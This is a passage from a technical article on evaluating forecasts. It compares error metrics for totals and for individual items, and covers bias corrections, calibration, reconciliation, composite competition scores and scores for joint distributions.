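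| Window | Recursive, total | Direct, total | Department, total | Recursive, items | Direct, items | Department, items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.298 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.819 |
| 2 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.410 | 0.824 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 0.565 | 0.368 | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.277 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.885 |

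*Scaled error on daily sales for the whole company and for products in single stores; lower is better.*

The recursive model was the best of the five on individual items in every window. On total sales, it came first in window 4 and last in window 5, while the direct model did the reverse. Ma and Fildes suggest that these swings come from errors shared between products, which training on item errors ignores. They call the final M5 ranking "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend that future competitions use several test windows. The fourth-placed team used a variant of the direct model and was surprised by its result, because the model had done poorly in earlier windows.

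The department model's results were much steadier. It came first or second on total sales in all five windows and beat the recursive model in four of them, but its item error was higher than the recursive model's in all five. Five consecutive windows from one retailer are a small sample, but they are much stronger evidence than the competition's single window that the two models' ranking reverses between totals and items.

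## Can one model be made accurate on both totals and items?

A retailer choosing between Ma and Fildes's two models would lose some accuracy on either totals or items, but it could try to fix one of the models. Most fixes raise or lower the forecasts so that they add up correctly. Removing a bias this way usually reduces squared errors on the items slightly, but it can increase logarithmic and absolute errors.

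### Correcting a model trained on logarithms

A model trained on the logarithm of costs usually forecasts too little once its forecasts are back in dollars. The statistician Naihua Duan proposed a correction in 1983, known as the *smearing factor*. The modeller takes past items with known outcomes, divides each outcome by its forecast, and averages the ratios:

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{y_i}{f_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ln y_i - \ln f_i}$$

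Multiplying every new forecast by $b$ turns it into an estimate of the mean, provided the ratios have the same distribution, lognormal or not, for all items. For the claims that cost 10, 20, 30, 40 or 400 with equal probability, a model trained on squared logarithmic error forecasts 39.5. The five ratios of cost to forecast average 2.53, and 39.5 × 2.53 gives the mean of 100.

The correction increases the logarithmic errors. For the earlier lognormal outcome with a log-variance of 1, the correction factor is 1.65. Applying it removes the 39% shortfall in the total but raises the MALE from 0.80 to 0.90 and the MSLE from 1.00 to 1.25.

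If the logarithmic errors average zero before the correction, multiplying by $b$ adds $(\ln b)^2$ to the MSLE. For lognormal outcomes with log-variance $\sigma^2$, this increases the MSLE by a fraction $\sigma^2/4$ of its original value, which is 2.5% when $\sigma^2$ is 0.1 and 50% when it is 2.

A ranking by logarithmic error therefore depends on whether the forecasts were corrected first. Suppose a second model is slightly worse, with a log-variance of 1.1. Its MSLE is 1.10 uncorrected and 1.40 corrected. If one team corrects the better model and another team doesn't correct the worse one, the worse model ranks higher, with an MSLE of 1.10 against 1.25, even though its total is 42% too low. Correcting both models restores the right order here, but correction can also change the order. A model with an uncorrected MSLE of 0.95 that needs a correction factor of 2 would rise to 1.43, behind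 both of these.

Avanzi and colleagues applied Duan's factor to all their networks and report that it was crucial for the totals. They calculated each factor on recently settled claims held back from training, after choosing the network's settings, so the correction could not influence that choice. They computed MALE and MSLE from the corrected forecasts. Since they don't report the uncorrected scores, we can't tell how much the correction reduced accuracy on individual claims.

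The factor could greatly increase the error on individual claims near settlement, because it multiplies the final cost while the metrics use only the unpaid part. Suppose an insurer has paid 90,000 on a claim and the network forecasts a final cost of 100,000. A factor of 1.2 raises that forecast to 120,000, which triples the forecast of the unpaid part from 10,000 to 30,000. Avanzi and colleagues call the factor blunt and suggest using different factors for different groups of claims, such as those from early and late accident quarters.

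The uncorrected case estimates were 33.6% too low in total. This shortfall varied little across the 50 portfolios, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Multiplying every case estimate by 1.51 would have brought the mean error on the total to zero and left a typical error of about 1.2%, compared with 8% for the recurrent network and 10% for the feed-forward network. A real insurer would have to estimate the factor from its own history, and the factor might change when claims handlers change their habits.

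A single factor can correct the total of the case estimates, but it could not make them competitive on individual claims, because it does not help distinguish expensive claims from cheap ones. The best factor lowers the MSLE only by the square of the average logarithmic error, and that average cannot exceed the MALE of 0.828. The MSLE would still be at least 1.36, more than twice the feed-forward network's 0.633.

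### Matching the total of the past data

Balance correction uses the ratio of the sums instead of the average of the ratios:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Multiplying the forecasts by $c$ makes them add up exactly to the observed total in the data used to fit the model. The smearing factor doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model forecasts 10 and 1,000 for two claims that cost 30 and 1,000. The ratios are 3 and 1, so the smearing factor is 2, and the corrected total is 2,020 instead of 1,030. The balance factor $c$ is 1.02, which gives the right total but leaves the forecast for the small claim far too low.

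Fissler and colleagues show how much this correction can matter on real data. They fitted several models to three-quarters of their workers' compensation claims and tested the models on the rest. The Gamma regression in the table is a standard model for skewed, positive costs.

| Model | Balance factor | Total error before | Total error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the logarithm of cost | 6.64 | −84.8% | +0.8% |
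| Gamma regression | 1.11 | −9.3% | +1.1% |
| Boosted trees | 1.19 | −15.7% | +0.7% |

*Errors on the test claims, calculated from the published bias per claim and mean cost.*

Before the correction, the first model's forecasts added up to only 15% of the true cost. The correction removed nearly all of that shortfall but added about 3.6 to the model's MSLE on the training data, since $(\ln 6.64)^2 = 3.6$.

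Neural networks often need this correction, unlike a linear regression fitted by least squares. One reason is *early stopping*: a modeller halts a network's training once its error on held-back data stops improving, usually before its error on the training data has reached its lowest point. The network in Richman and Wüthrich's study also has an exponential output, which keeps its forecasts positive. For that kind of output, the lowest squared error satisfies

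$$\sum_i f_i\,(f_i - y_i) = 0$$

This condition gives more weight to errors on large forecasts, so the unweighted sum of the errors may not be zero even after the model is fully trained.

Richman and Wüthrich trained ten versions of each network from different random starts, corrected each one and averaged their forecasts. They did this separately for each accident year, starting with the oldest. The final costs of recent claims were still unknown, so the sum in the numerator of $c$ included the networks' own earlier forecasts. If the forecast for one year is too low, the correction for the next year can therefore be too small.

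To check for this, they retrained the networks with the true final costs in place of those forecasts. The error on the total was similar, at −377 instead of −296, which suggests that little bias had built up from year to year. They report no results without the correction, so this test doesn't measure its effect. They write that its effectiveness needs more research.

A balanced model can also be wrong on new claims. In the oldest accident year with payments still to come, the corrected network forecast outstanding costs of 173 when the true figure was 353. In the liability portfolio, the corrected forecasts were still 17.3% too low in total.

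A correction works better when it uses more past data. In the earlier example, the model's forecasts are 2 too low on average, with noise of 40 per item and outcomes averaging 100. If the errors are independent, an estimate of the bias from 10,000 past items is typically off by $40/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.4$ per item. Correcting for the estimated bias reduces the typical error on the total of 10,000 new items from 2.0% to about 0.6%, but reduces the item RMSE only from 40.05 to 40.00. With fewer than 400 past items, the estimate is typically off by more than the bias itself, so the correction makes the forecasts less accurate on average.

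Shared errors are a bigger problem. If the errors on different items have a correlation of 0.01 within each year, all the forecasts share an error of about 4 in a typical year. A correction based on one year of data would include that year's shared error, however many items the data covered. Correcting a bias of 2 would be worthwhile only with more than four independent years of data.

### Correct averages at every forecast level

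A forecast total can be correct because opposite errors cancel out, as in the shop that forecast 90 units for each new product and 110 for each old one when both sold 100 on average. The shop's balance factor is exactly 1, so balance correction does not change its forecasts.

A model is *auto-calibrated* if, among all the items that have the same forecast, the average outcome equals that forecast:

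$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f\,] = f$$

The shop's model fails this test at both forecast values, 90 and 110, because the items that received each forecast had an average outcome of 100. Replacing each forecast with that average keeps the total right when the mix of new and old products changes, and it lowers the item RMSE from 51 to 50.

In practice, items rarely have exactly the same forecast, so the modeller has to group items with similar forecasts. *Isotonic regression* does this by sorting the items by forecast and merging neighbouring groups until the average outcome never falls as the forecast rises. Fissler and colleagues recommend it for checking auto-calibration, and the fitted curve can also be used to correct the forecasts.

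With enough data, this repair cannot increase the expected squared error on items, because

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-f)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f]-f\big)^2$$

and the correction removes the last term. With limited data it can do harm, especially among the highest forecasts, where there are few items to average. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* sets auto-calibration aside because the models in that study had an overall shortfall, not opposite errors in different groups. But a model that is right on average at every forecast level must also be right in total.

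Auto-calibration doesn't require a model to distinguish between items. A model that forecasts the overall mean for every claim is auto-calibrated and gets the total right, but it's useless to a claims handler. Auto-calibration also doesn't guarantee correct totals for segments. If a model forecasts 5,000 for every claim, and half the claims are from men and average 6,000 while the other half are from women and average 4,000, the forecasts are auto-calibrated but the totals for men and women are both wrong.

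The modeller can correct each segment directly by calculating a separate balance factor for it. Fissler and colleagues' results show why one overall factor may not be enough. Before they applied such a factor, the Gamma regression's test forecasts were too low by 178 for women and 1,029 for men, with each group's total shortfall divided by the number of all test claims. Afterwards, the forecasts were 237 too high for women and 91 too low for men. The correction greatly reduced the error in the total and the error for men, but increased the error for women.

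The correction also made the Gamma regression's large forecasts less reliable. When Fissler and colleagues weighted each error by the size of its forecast, the average error on the test claims went from about −10 million to +40 million. For the boosted trees, it shrank from −68 million to −7 million.

Some models balance their segments without any extra step. The Poisson regression in the same study satisfies

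$$\sum_i x_{ij}\,(f_i - y_i) = 0$$

on its training data for every feature $j$, where $x_{ij}$ is the value of that feature for item $i$. Its training forecasts therefore add up correctly for women and for men. On the test claims they were only 105 and 20 too high, measured in the same way. A modeller can't extend this to every possible segment, because each additional segment leaves fewer past items from which to estimate its average.

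Insurance policies raise another problem because they cover different lengths of time. Suppose one policy has claims of 1,200 over a full year and another has claims of 100 over three months, a rate of 400 a year. The plain average of the two rates is 800 a year. Charging that rate for the 1.25 years of cover would bring in only 1,000, but the claims total 1,300. Weighting each rate by its length of cover gives 1,040 a year, which would bring in the full 1,300.

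*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) therefore recommends checking calibration with these weights and comparing policies by their yearly rate instead of their total premium. A low-risk policy lasting a year and a high-risk policy lasting a month can have the same total premium, so a check based on total premium could miss one subsidising the other.

### Training with more weight on large items

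Instead of correcting the forecasts afterwards, a modeller can give large items more weight during training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, the feed-forward network minimises a weighted average of squared errors with the weights

$$w_i = \left(\frac{y_i}{\bar y}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $y_i$ is the true amount outstanding, $\bar y$ is its average and $\alpha$ is a setting chosen by its effect on past totals. With $\alpha = 1$, a claim ten times the average size has ten times the weight. The study argues that these weights express the insurer's aim of an approximately unbiased total.

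They do not do so when the outcome is uncertain. By Gneiting's result on weighted scores, the best forecast under this training loss is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^{1+\alpha}]}{\mathbb{E}[Y^{\alpha}]}$$

This equals the mean only if $\alpha = 0$ or the outcome is certain. For the claims that cost between 10 and 400:

| $\alpha$ | Best forecast per claim | Error on the expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
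| 0.5 | 217 | +117% |
| 1 | 326 | +226% |

The weights can still improve a total if something else is making the forecasts too low, because they push the forecasts up. Choosing $\alpha$ by its effect on past totals makes the two errors roughly cancel. But the size of the push varies by claim. For lognormal outcomes, the best forecast under the weights is $e^{\alpha\sigma^2}$ times the mean. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that is 65% too high for a new claim with a log-variance of 1, but only 13% too high for a more settled one with a log-variance of 0.25. The total may therefore be right while both segments are wrong, and its error will change if the mix of new and old claims changes.

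For the reinforcement-learning agent, the weights correct a different problem, which is that its error measure can favor forecasts that are too low. The accuracy part of its reward uses a symmetric percentage error, which divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Without weights, the best single forecast for our example claim under this error is 30, well below the mean. As $\alpha$ increases past about 0.4, the best forecast jumps from 30 to 400, and no value of $\alpha$ makes it 100.

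The study offers evidence that the models needed some upward correction. In ten simple portfolios without weights, they severely underestimated the largest third of claims, which pulled down the forecast total. The shortfall on the total is better evidence of bias than the shortfall on large claims, because sorting claims by their actual cost makes even a perfect forecaster look biased. Someone who correctly forecasts the mean of 100 for every claim in the example will be 300 too low on those that cost 400 and too high on all the others.

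The study concludes that the weights substantially improved the totals while keeping accuracy on individual claims competitive. Even with the weights, both models' totals on the complex data were far too low. The study also suggests that the weights may have added to the agent's overestimates on older claims by making small outstanding amounts matter less in training.

A safer choice is a weight known when the forecast is made, such as the length of cover or the current case estimate. Such a weight multiplies an item's penalty by the same factor whatever the outcome, so the mean remains the best forecast. The model still fits large items more closely, but it fits small ones less well.

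### Making forecasts at several levels add up

An organisation may already have a separate forecast of the total that it trusts more than the sum of its item forecasts. *Reconciliation* adjusts both until they agree. Let $T$ be the separate forecast of the total, $V$ the variance of its error and $v_i$ the error variance of item $i$'s forecast. One common approach chooses adjusted item forecasts $\tilde f_i$ that minimise

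$$\sum_i \frac{(\tilde f_i - f_i)^2}{v_i} + \frac{\big(\sum_i \tilde f_i - T\big)^2}{V}$$

The first term keeps each item close to its original forecast, and the second keeps their sum close to $T$. The solution divides the gap between the two totals according to how uncertain each forecast is:

$$\tilde f_i = f_i + \frac{v_i}{V + \sum_j v_j}\Big(T - \sum_j f_j\Big)$$

Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 100 and 300 for two products, with typical errors of 10 and 30, and separately forecasts total sales of 440. If the forecast of the total and the sum of the product forecasts both have a typical error of 31.6, each moves halfway toward the other, to 420. The product forecasts become 102 and 318.

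Whether this improves accuracy depends on the separate forecast of the total. The table shows the typical error at each level, measured against expected sales and assuming the forecasts' errors are independent.

| Level | Before | After, if $T$ is unbiased | After, if $T$ is 60 too high on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| Product 2 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 35.0 |
| Sum of the products | 31.6 | 22.4 | 37.4 |

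Reconciling the forecasts improves every level with an unbiased total but makes every level worse with the biased one, although the result is still better than relying on $T$ alone, which would have a typical error of 68. A planner should therefore check the bias at each level before reconciling.

Reconciliation can also move item forecasts away from their target. If a model forecasts the median, 30, for each of the 1,000 example claims and the insurer adjusts the forecasts to match a correct total of 100,000, each forecast becomes 100. The RMSE falls from 166 to 150, but the MAE rises from 82 to 120.

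Ma and Fildes's department model divides its department forecasts among products, with no compromise between the two levels. On real sales data, averaged over the five test windows, its error on total sales was 31% lower than the recursive model's, but its error on products in single stores was about 3% higher. The two models also differ in other ways, so dividing the department forecasts may not explain all of the difference in error.

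A modeller can instead build both levels into the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y_i)\right)^2$$

The second term penalises the average signed error, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Forecasting the mean lowers both terms, so they don't conflict in principle. For a linear regression with an intercept, the extra term changes nothing, because ordinary least squares already makes the average training error zero. The extra term can help a network whose training stops early, and the modeller can add a similar penalty for each segment. But a flexible network may also reduce the extra term by making large errors that cancel on the training data and may not cancel on new data.

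Combining absolute errors on items with squared error on the total does create a conflict. For the example claims, the first term is lowest at a forecast of 30 and the second at 100. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the portfolio is large, the combined loss is lowest at 70. The total is then 30% too low, and the MAE is 102 instead of 82.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

None of these repairs can make one number equal both the mean and the median of a skewed outcome. For the example claim, the mean is 100 and the median is 30.

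A model that forecasts the full probability distribution can supply both. For example, a network could forecast the average $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the logarithm of each claim's cost. If the costs are lognormal, then

$$\text{median}_i = e^{\mu_i} \qquad \text{mean}_i = e^{\mu_i + \sigma_i^2/2}$$

The insurer adds up the means to get the reserve and uses the medians where absolute error matters. In effect, each claim has its own correction factor, $e^{\sigma_i^2/2}$, instead of one smearing factor for the whole portfolio. Avanzi and colleagues point out that such models also describe a forecast's uncertainty, though their own networks produce only single numbers.

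To find a level that the total will exceed only one time in twenty, the insurer also has to model how the claims vary together.

The total still needs checking, because the mean depends heavily on the estimated variance. If the true log-variance is 1.2 and the model estimates 1.0, the reserve will be almost 10% too low even if every median is exactly right.

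## Which metrics suit totals, items or both?

A metric suits a decision if models with lower scores lead to better decisions. The finance director, the claims handler and the stock planner make different decisions, so no single metric suits all three. They can still choose their metrics by the same procedure:

1. Name the decision that depends on the forecast, such as how many units to order or how much money to set aside.
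2. Name the level of the decision: one item, a segment or the total.
3. Name the quantity that the decision needs. Amounts that someone will add up need the mean. If forecasting too much and too little have different costs, the decision needs a quantile, which is the median when the two costs are equal. If the question is only which items to look at first, their order is enough.
4. Choose a metric that is consistent with that quantity.
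5. Fix the metric before anyone sees the results.
6. Add checks for errors that the metric cannot detect.

Fissler and colleagues follow a similar procedure. After choosing the quantity, they check each model's calibration and compare the models on data that no model was trained on. The fifth step comes from Fissler and Ziegel, who point out that anyone who picks the metric after seeing the data can manipulate the ranking. They would also tell the forecasters in advance which metric will be used. If an organisation knows what each error costs, they recommend using that cost as the metric.

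Suppose a shop loses 3 dollars of profit for each unit it is short and 1 dollar for each unit left over. Daily demand for a product is equally likely to be 2, 4, 5, 9 or 10 units. The best order is 9 units, the smallest order that covers demand on at least 75% of days. This is the quantile of demand at level 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

| Daily order | What it is | MAE | RMSE | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
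| 5 | median | 2.6 | 3.2 | $6.20 |
| 6 | mean | 2.8 | 3.0 | $5.60 |
| 9 | 75% quantile | 3.4 | 4.3 | $3.80 |

The order that loses the least money has the worst MAE and the worst RMSE. The metric that fits this decision is the *quantile loss*, also known as the pinball loss. For a quantile at level $\alpha$, a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$Q_\alpha(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y - x) & \text{if } y > x \\ (1 - \alpha)(x - y) & \text{if } y \le x \end{cases}$$

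With $\alpha = 0.75$, this is exactly a quarter of the shop's loss in dollars, so it ranks the three orders correctly.

If the shop has 1,000 products like this one, its orders add up to 9,000 units a day, but expected demand is only 6,000. The finance team therefore needs the means for its sales budget, since a budget based on the orders would be 50% too high.

A better score doesn't always change the decision. If the shop can order only in cases of 12, forecasts of 14 and 20 both lead to an order of two cases. *Error measures* therefore suggests simulating the steps from forecast to decision, even in simplified form, to find out whether a more accurate forecast has any business value.

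### Metrics for five decisions

| Decision | Quantity needed | Metric for ranking models | Checks to add | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a reserve or budget | mean of the total | root mean squared total error over many dates | bias by segment, squared error on items | item errors can cancel, but each date gives only one total |
| Price a single risk | mean of each item | squared error, or another metric consistent for the mean | calibration by price level and segment | premiums should cover costs without one group paying for another |
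| Sort claims for attention | order of the items | share of the cost in the top-ranked claims, or a Gini score | cost-weighted win rate against handlers' estimates | the order matters, not the level of the forecasts |
| Stock each product | quantile of each item | quantile loss | share of days on which demand exceeds the order | shortages and leftovers have different costs |
| Describe typical relative accuracy | median or geometric mean of each item | MALE or MSLE | total error, number of zero or negative values | double and half the outcome count equally |

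An insurer with only five yearly totals cannot use them to rank models of similar accuracy, because chance affects each total too much. It can still use them to reject or correct a model with a large, consistent bias. It can then rank the remaining models by squared error on individual claims, which also targets the mean and uses thousands of outcomes.

The segments to check first are those with the largest outstanding cost. In the simulated portfolios of *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, the last 15 of the 40 accident quarters hold about 80% of that cost. A forecast that is 10% too low for those quarters makes the total about 8% too low, while the same percentage error in the first 25 quarters makes it only about 2% too low.

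After choosing a model, an organisation can monitor it for bias with a *tracking signal*, the running sum of the errors divided by the MAE. *Error measures* gives a rule of thumb that a signal consistently above 4 or below −4 indicates bias. But a single crossing is weak evidence. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about three in ten unbiased forecasts will have a signal outside those limits after ten periods, and the share grows as more periods are added.

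Pricing a policy and forecasting the portfolio's total both need the mean, so one model can serve both purposes. They need different checks because the total can be correct even when some customers subsidize others. Wüthrich therefore wants premiums to cover claims at each price level, a property called calibration. Calibration alone cannot rank models, because charging everyone the average premium would also be calibrated. Fissler and colleagues show that a strictly consistent metric measures both calibration and the ability to tell items apart, so the table uses such a metric to rank models and calibration as a check.

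A claims manager who has time to review only some claims needs a model that ranks them well by cost. The simplest measure of this is the share of the total cost that falls on the top-ranked tenth of claims. A *Gini score* summarises the whole ranking, and is higher when more of the cost falls on the claims that the model ranks highest.

In the earlier portfolio with 99 small claims and one of 1,000,000, models A and B both give the large claim the highest forecast. A manager with time for one claim would pick the large one with either model, even though model B's total is 45.5% too low. Baygin and colleagues constructed a similar example with three sets of predicted probabilities. All three have a ROC-AUC of 0.825, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. But their calibration slopes, which should be 1, are 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52, so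 the first set is too cautious and the third is too extreme.

The win rate helps a manager decide whether to replace the handlers' estimates, but not which claims to review first. Avanzi and colleagues considered weighting each claim by its final cost, but chose the amount outstanding because it also emphasises early-stage claims, which have more left to forecast.

For stock, the planner can count how often demand exceeds the order. If the order is set at the 75% quantile, that should happen on no more than about a quarter of days. *Error measures* shows how to test such a count, using forecast ranges that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. If only 90 out of 100 ranges do, the test statistic is 5.26, above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

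MALE and MSLE suit statements such as "forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.7". Such a statement is incomplete without saying how values at or below zero were handled and how many items this affected, because a few such items can dominate the MSLE.

### When is MAPE defensible?

MAPE is easy to explain. It is a reasonable choice if all outcomes are well above zero, a given percentage error matters equally on every item, and the outcomes are fairly predictable.

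*Error measures* illustrates the last condition with a fair die. The average roll is 3.5, but a forecast of 3.5 has an expected MAPE of 71%, compared with 61% for a forecast of 3 and 52% for a forecast of 2. Forecasting 2 for every roll would give the lowest MAPE of the three, but the forecast total would be 43% too low on average.

The problem nearly disappears when uncertainty is low. If an outcome is equally likely to be 90, 100 or 110, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 100, which is also the mean. For lognormal outcomes, the total of the forecasts that minimise expected MAPE is only 1.5% too low when the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.1 (roughly 10% uncertainty), but 31% too low when the standard deviation is 0.5.

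The symmetric percentage error, which divides the error by the average of forecast and outcome, doesn't solve the problem of zeros. A product that sells nothing has an error of 200% whether the forecast was 1 unit or 1,000. Some software leaves these products out, so the size of the forecast doesn't affect the score there either.

Forecasters disagree about whether MAPE's asymmetry affects how people forecast. *Error measures* suggests that it could tempt a statistically skilled forecaster to cut every forecast by, say, 10%. Patrick Bower, a supply-chain director, calls this a myth in the journal Foresight (2025). About 20 years ago, Bower led a consulting team that studied demand forecasts in several businesses. All the businesses forecast too high, whichever accuracy measure they used, mainly because sales and marketing staff believed in their own plans. Bower suspects that few of those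 staff knew how their company calculated accuracy.

This is one consultant's experience, but it is plausible for forecasts that people make or adjust. It may not apply to machine learning, because a program that tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the lowest MAPE will tend to select low forecasts even if nobody intends it.

### One metric or several?

Gneiting argues for naming either one metric or one quantity in advance. He objects to the common practice of asking for a forecast without specifying either, then scoring it with whatever metrics the evaluator likes. In the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, he found 32 papers that summarised forecast accuracy as an average score. Of these, 21 used squared error, 10 used absolute error, 8 used absolute percentage error and 4 used other metrics, with some papers using more than one.

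Naming one metric prevents a team from picking whichever metric its model wins on. If two models are equally good and a team tries five metrics with independent results, its model will win on at least one 97% of the time. Results on real metrics are correlated, so the chance is lower, but it is still more than half. But a single metric can miss an error that matters. For example, item RMSE barely changes when a small bias makes a large portfolio's total 5% too low.

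*Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* uses the ratio of the forecast total to the true total as its primary metric and the RMSE on individual claims as a secondary one. In the simple simulations, the RMSE separated two models with nearly equal average totals. This approach leaves open how much accuracy on individual claims an insurer should give up for a better total.

The insurer can settle that in advance by setting a limit on error in the total. For example, it could use the model with the lowest RMSE on individual claims among those whose root mean squared error on the total is below 5%. The limit is a judgement, but managers can discuss it in terms of money before they know which model it would select.

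Avanzi and colleagues chose their networks' settings by the mean squared error of the logarithm of cost, then reported the networks' total error, MALE, MSLE and win rates. These measures showed that the recurrent network forecast totals better, while the feed-forward network forecast individual claims better. The recurrent network also did worse against the case estimates, with a higher cost-weighted win rate than the feed-forward network in only 15 of the 50 portfolios.

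The models ranked differently on the four metrics, so the team had to use judgement to choose between them. They concluded that the recurrent network adds limited value in this setting, partly because it is more complex and takes about 50% longer to run. An insurer that cares only about the reserve could reasonably conclude otherwise from the same results.

A team can combine these approaches. Gneiting objects to ranking one set of forecasts by metrics that are minimized by different quantities, such as the mean or the median. A team can avoid this problem by naming the metric that will decide the ranking and using the others only to describe the errors. If a model forecasts whole distributions, the team can also score its means by squared error and its medians by absolute error.

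### Combining metrics into one score

Another way to get a single winner is to add metrics together. Nicolas Vandeput did this in VN1, a 2024 competition in which more than 250 individuals and teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. Writing in Foresight, he gives the formula

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum_i \lvert f_i - y_i \rvert}{\sum_i y_i} + \frac{\left\lvert \sum_i (f_i - y_i) \right\rvert}{\sum_i y_i}$$

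Adding the absolute total error to the WAPE gives a metric for both totals and items. Vandeput uses it with all his clients and calls it "the best compromise I can think of", though not a perfect measure.

The second term corrects a serious weakness of the first. The product in the earlier example sells nothing on 60% of days and five units on the others. Forecasting zero every day gives a WAPE of 100%, better than the 120% from forecasting the mean of 2. But the zero forecasts also have a total error of −100%, which raises their score to 200%. Over many days, the mean forecast has a total error near zero, so its score stays at about 120%.

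When a score adds WAPE and absolute total error, the weight given to each can change which model ranks first. If model C has a WAPE of 40% and an absolute total error of 1%, while model D has 36% and 6%, C scores better with equal weights, but D scores better when WAPE gets twice the weight.

| Model | WAPE | Absolute total error | Plain sum | Sum with WAPE counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 1 | 41 | 81 |
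| D | 36 | 6 | 42 | 78 |

Model C wins on the plain sum, but model D wins if WAPE has more than 1.25 times the weight of total error. Using the plain sum means assuming that one percentage point of WAPE costs the business as much as one point of total error. A retailer could check this by estimating both costs. If a point of WAPE costs $15,000 in shortages and leftovers, and a point of total error costs $10,000 in warehouse space and staff, the right weight is 1.5 and model D is the better choice.

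The weights also change which forecast is best. For the earlier claims that cost 10, 20, 30, 40 or 400 with equal probability, the table gives the expected scores in a large portfolio of independent claims:

| Forecast for every claim | WAPE | Absolute total error | Plain sum | Sum with WAPE counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 82 | 70 | 152 | 234 |
| 40 | 84 | 60 | 144 | 228 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 240 |

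The plain sum is lowest when the forecast is the mean, 100. If WAPE is counted twice, the forecast with the lowest score is 40, which makes the total 60% too low. A small change to a reasonable-looking formula can therefore bring back the bias that the second term was meant to prevent.

A composite score also doesn't show how much of it comes from error on individual items and how much from error on the total. The absolute total error cannot exceed the WAPE, so the VN1 score lies between one and two times the WAPE. The winning score of 46.4% could therefore come from any WAPE between 23.2% and 46.4%. The runner-up scored 46.6%. A retailer cannot tell from these scores alone which of the two did better on individual products or on total sales.

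The total error in the score comes from one test period, and Vandeput acknowledges that a single period is always prone to luck. A forecast that repeated the last observed sales scored 50.7% and took 12th place, while a 12-week moving average scored 80.5%. Vandeput explains that the moving average included the busy weeks at the end of the year, so its forecast for the following months was too high. He thinks repeating the last observed sales would probably have had a much smaller advantage if the test had started a few weeks later.

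Composite metrics can be unclear even to competitors. On Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, a participant in a contest to forecast commodity prices asked whether the score was half the MAE plus half the RMSE, and was told that the organisers normalise the values first. The normalisation matters because dividing one of the metrics by a larger number reduces its weight in the sum.

Organisers can instead publish separate rankings. IEEE DataPort's *Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition* lists a forecasting track, an energy trading track and a combined ranking. According to *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (2025), a forecast has value only if it leads to better decisions, and revenue is a natural score for trading. Separate rankings show whether the most accurate forecasters also earn the most, which a single score would not show.

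A company comparing a few models can often avoid choosing exact weights. If a third model has a WAPE of 41% and a total error of 3%, model C beats it on both, so the company can drop it whatever the weights. The company only has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other to choose between C and D.

### Scoring forecasts of the whole joint distribution

A forecast of the joint distribution describes how each item varies and how the items vary together. The latter matters for the total because a very high or very low total is more likely when items tend to rise and fall together. Scoring each item's distribution separately cannot detect errors in the correlations.

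Kolassa, in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, names two metrics for such forecasts. The *energy score* compares simulated portfolios with the real one:

$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\lVert X - y \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert$$

Here $y$ is the list of actual outcomes, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent simulations from the forecast, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The first term is the average distance from the simulations to the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between simulations, so that a forecaster does not gain by understating uncertainty. A lower score is better.

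The *variogram score* compares the differences between pairs of items:

$$\text{VS} = \sum_{i<j} \big( \lvert y_i - y_j \rvert^p - \mathbb{E}\lvert X_i - X_j \rvert^p \big)^2$$

The analyst chooses the power $p$, which is 1 in the following example, and can also give some pairs more weight.

Suppose two products each sell either 0 or 10 units with equal probability, and both always sell the same amount. The first of three models forecasts this joint distribution exactly. The second has the right distribution for each product but treats them as independent. The third correctly forecasts that both sell the same amount, but forecasts 50 units too many for each.

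| Model | Energy score, both items | Variogram score | Energy score, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Items treated as independent | 4.3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 50 too high for each item | 67.2 | 0 | 95.0 |

*Expected scores.*

The variogram score easily detects the missing correlation, but it gives a perfect score to a model whose total is 100 units too high. This happens because adding the same amount to every item leaves the differences between items unchanged. The energy score detects both errors, but here it penalises the wrong correlation only mildly. For a reserve, it therefore makes sense to add up each simulated portfolio and score the resulting distribution of the total as well.

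The logarithmic score, a common metric for probability forecasts, penalises a forecast for giving a low probability density to what happened. Kolassa warns against using it for items and their total together, because a forecast in which the items don't add up to the total can score better than the correct one. This can happen because the items determine the total, so the correct joint distribution has no ordinary density. An analyst can avoid this problem by applying the score to the items alone. Kolassa thinks metrics for joint distributions are at an early stage and calls for more research.

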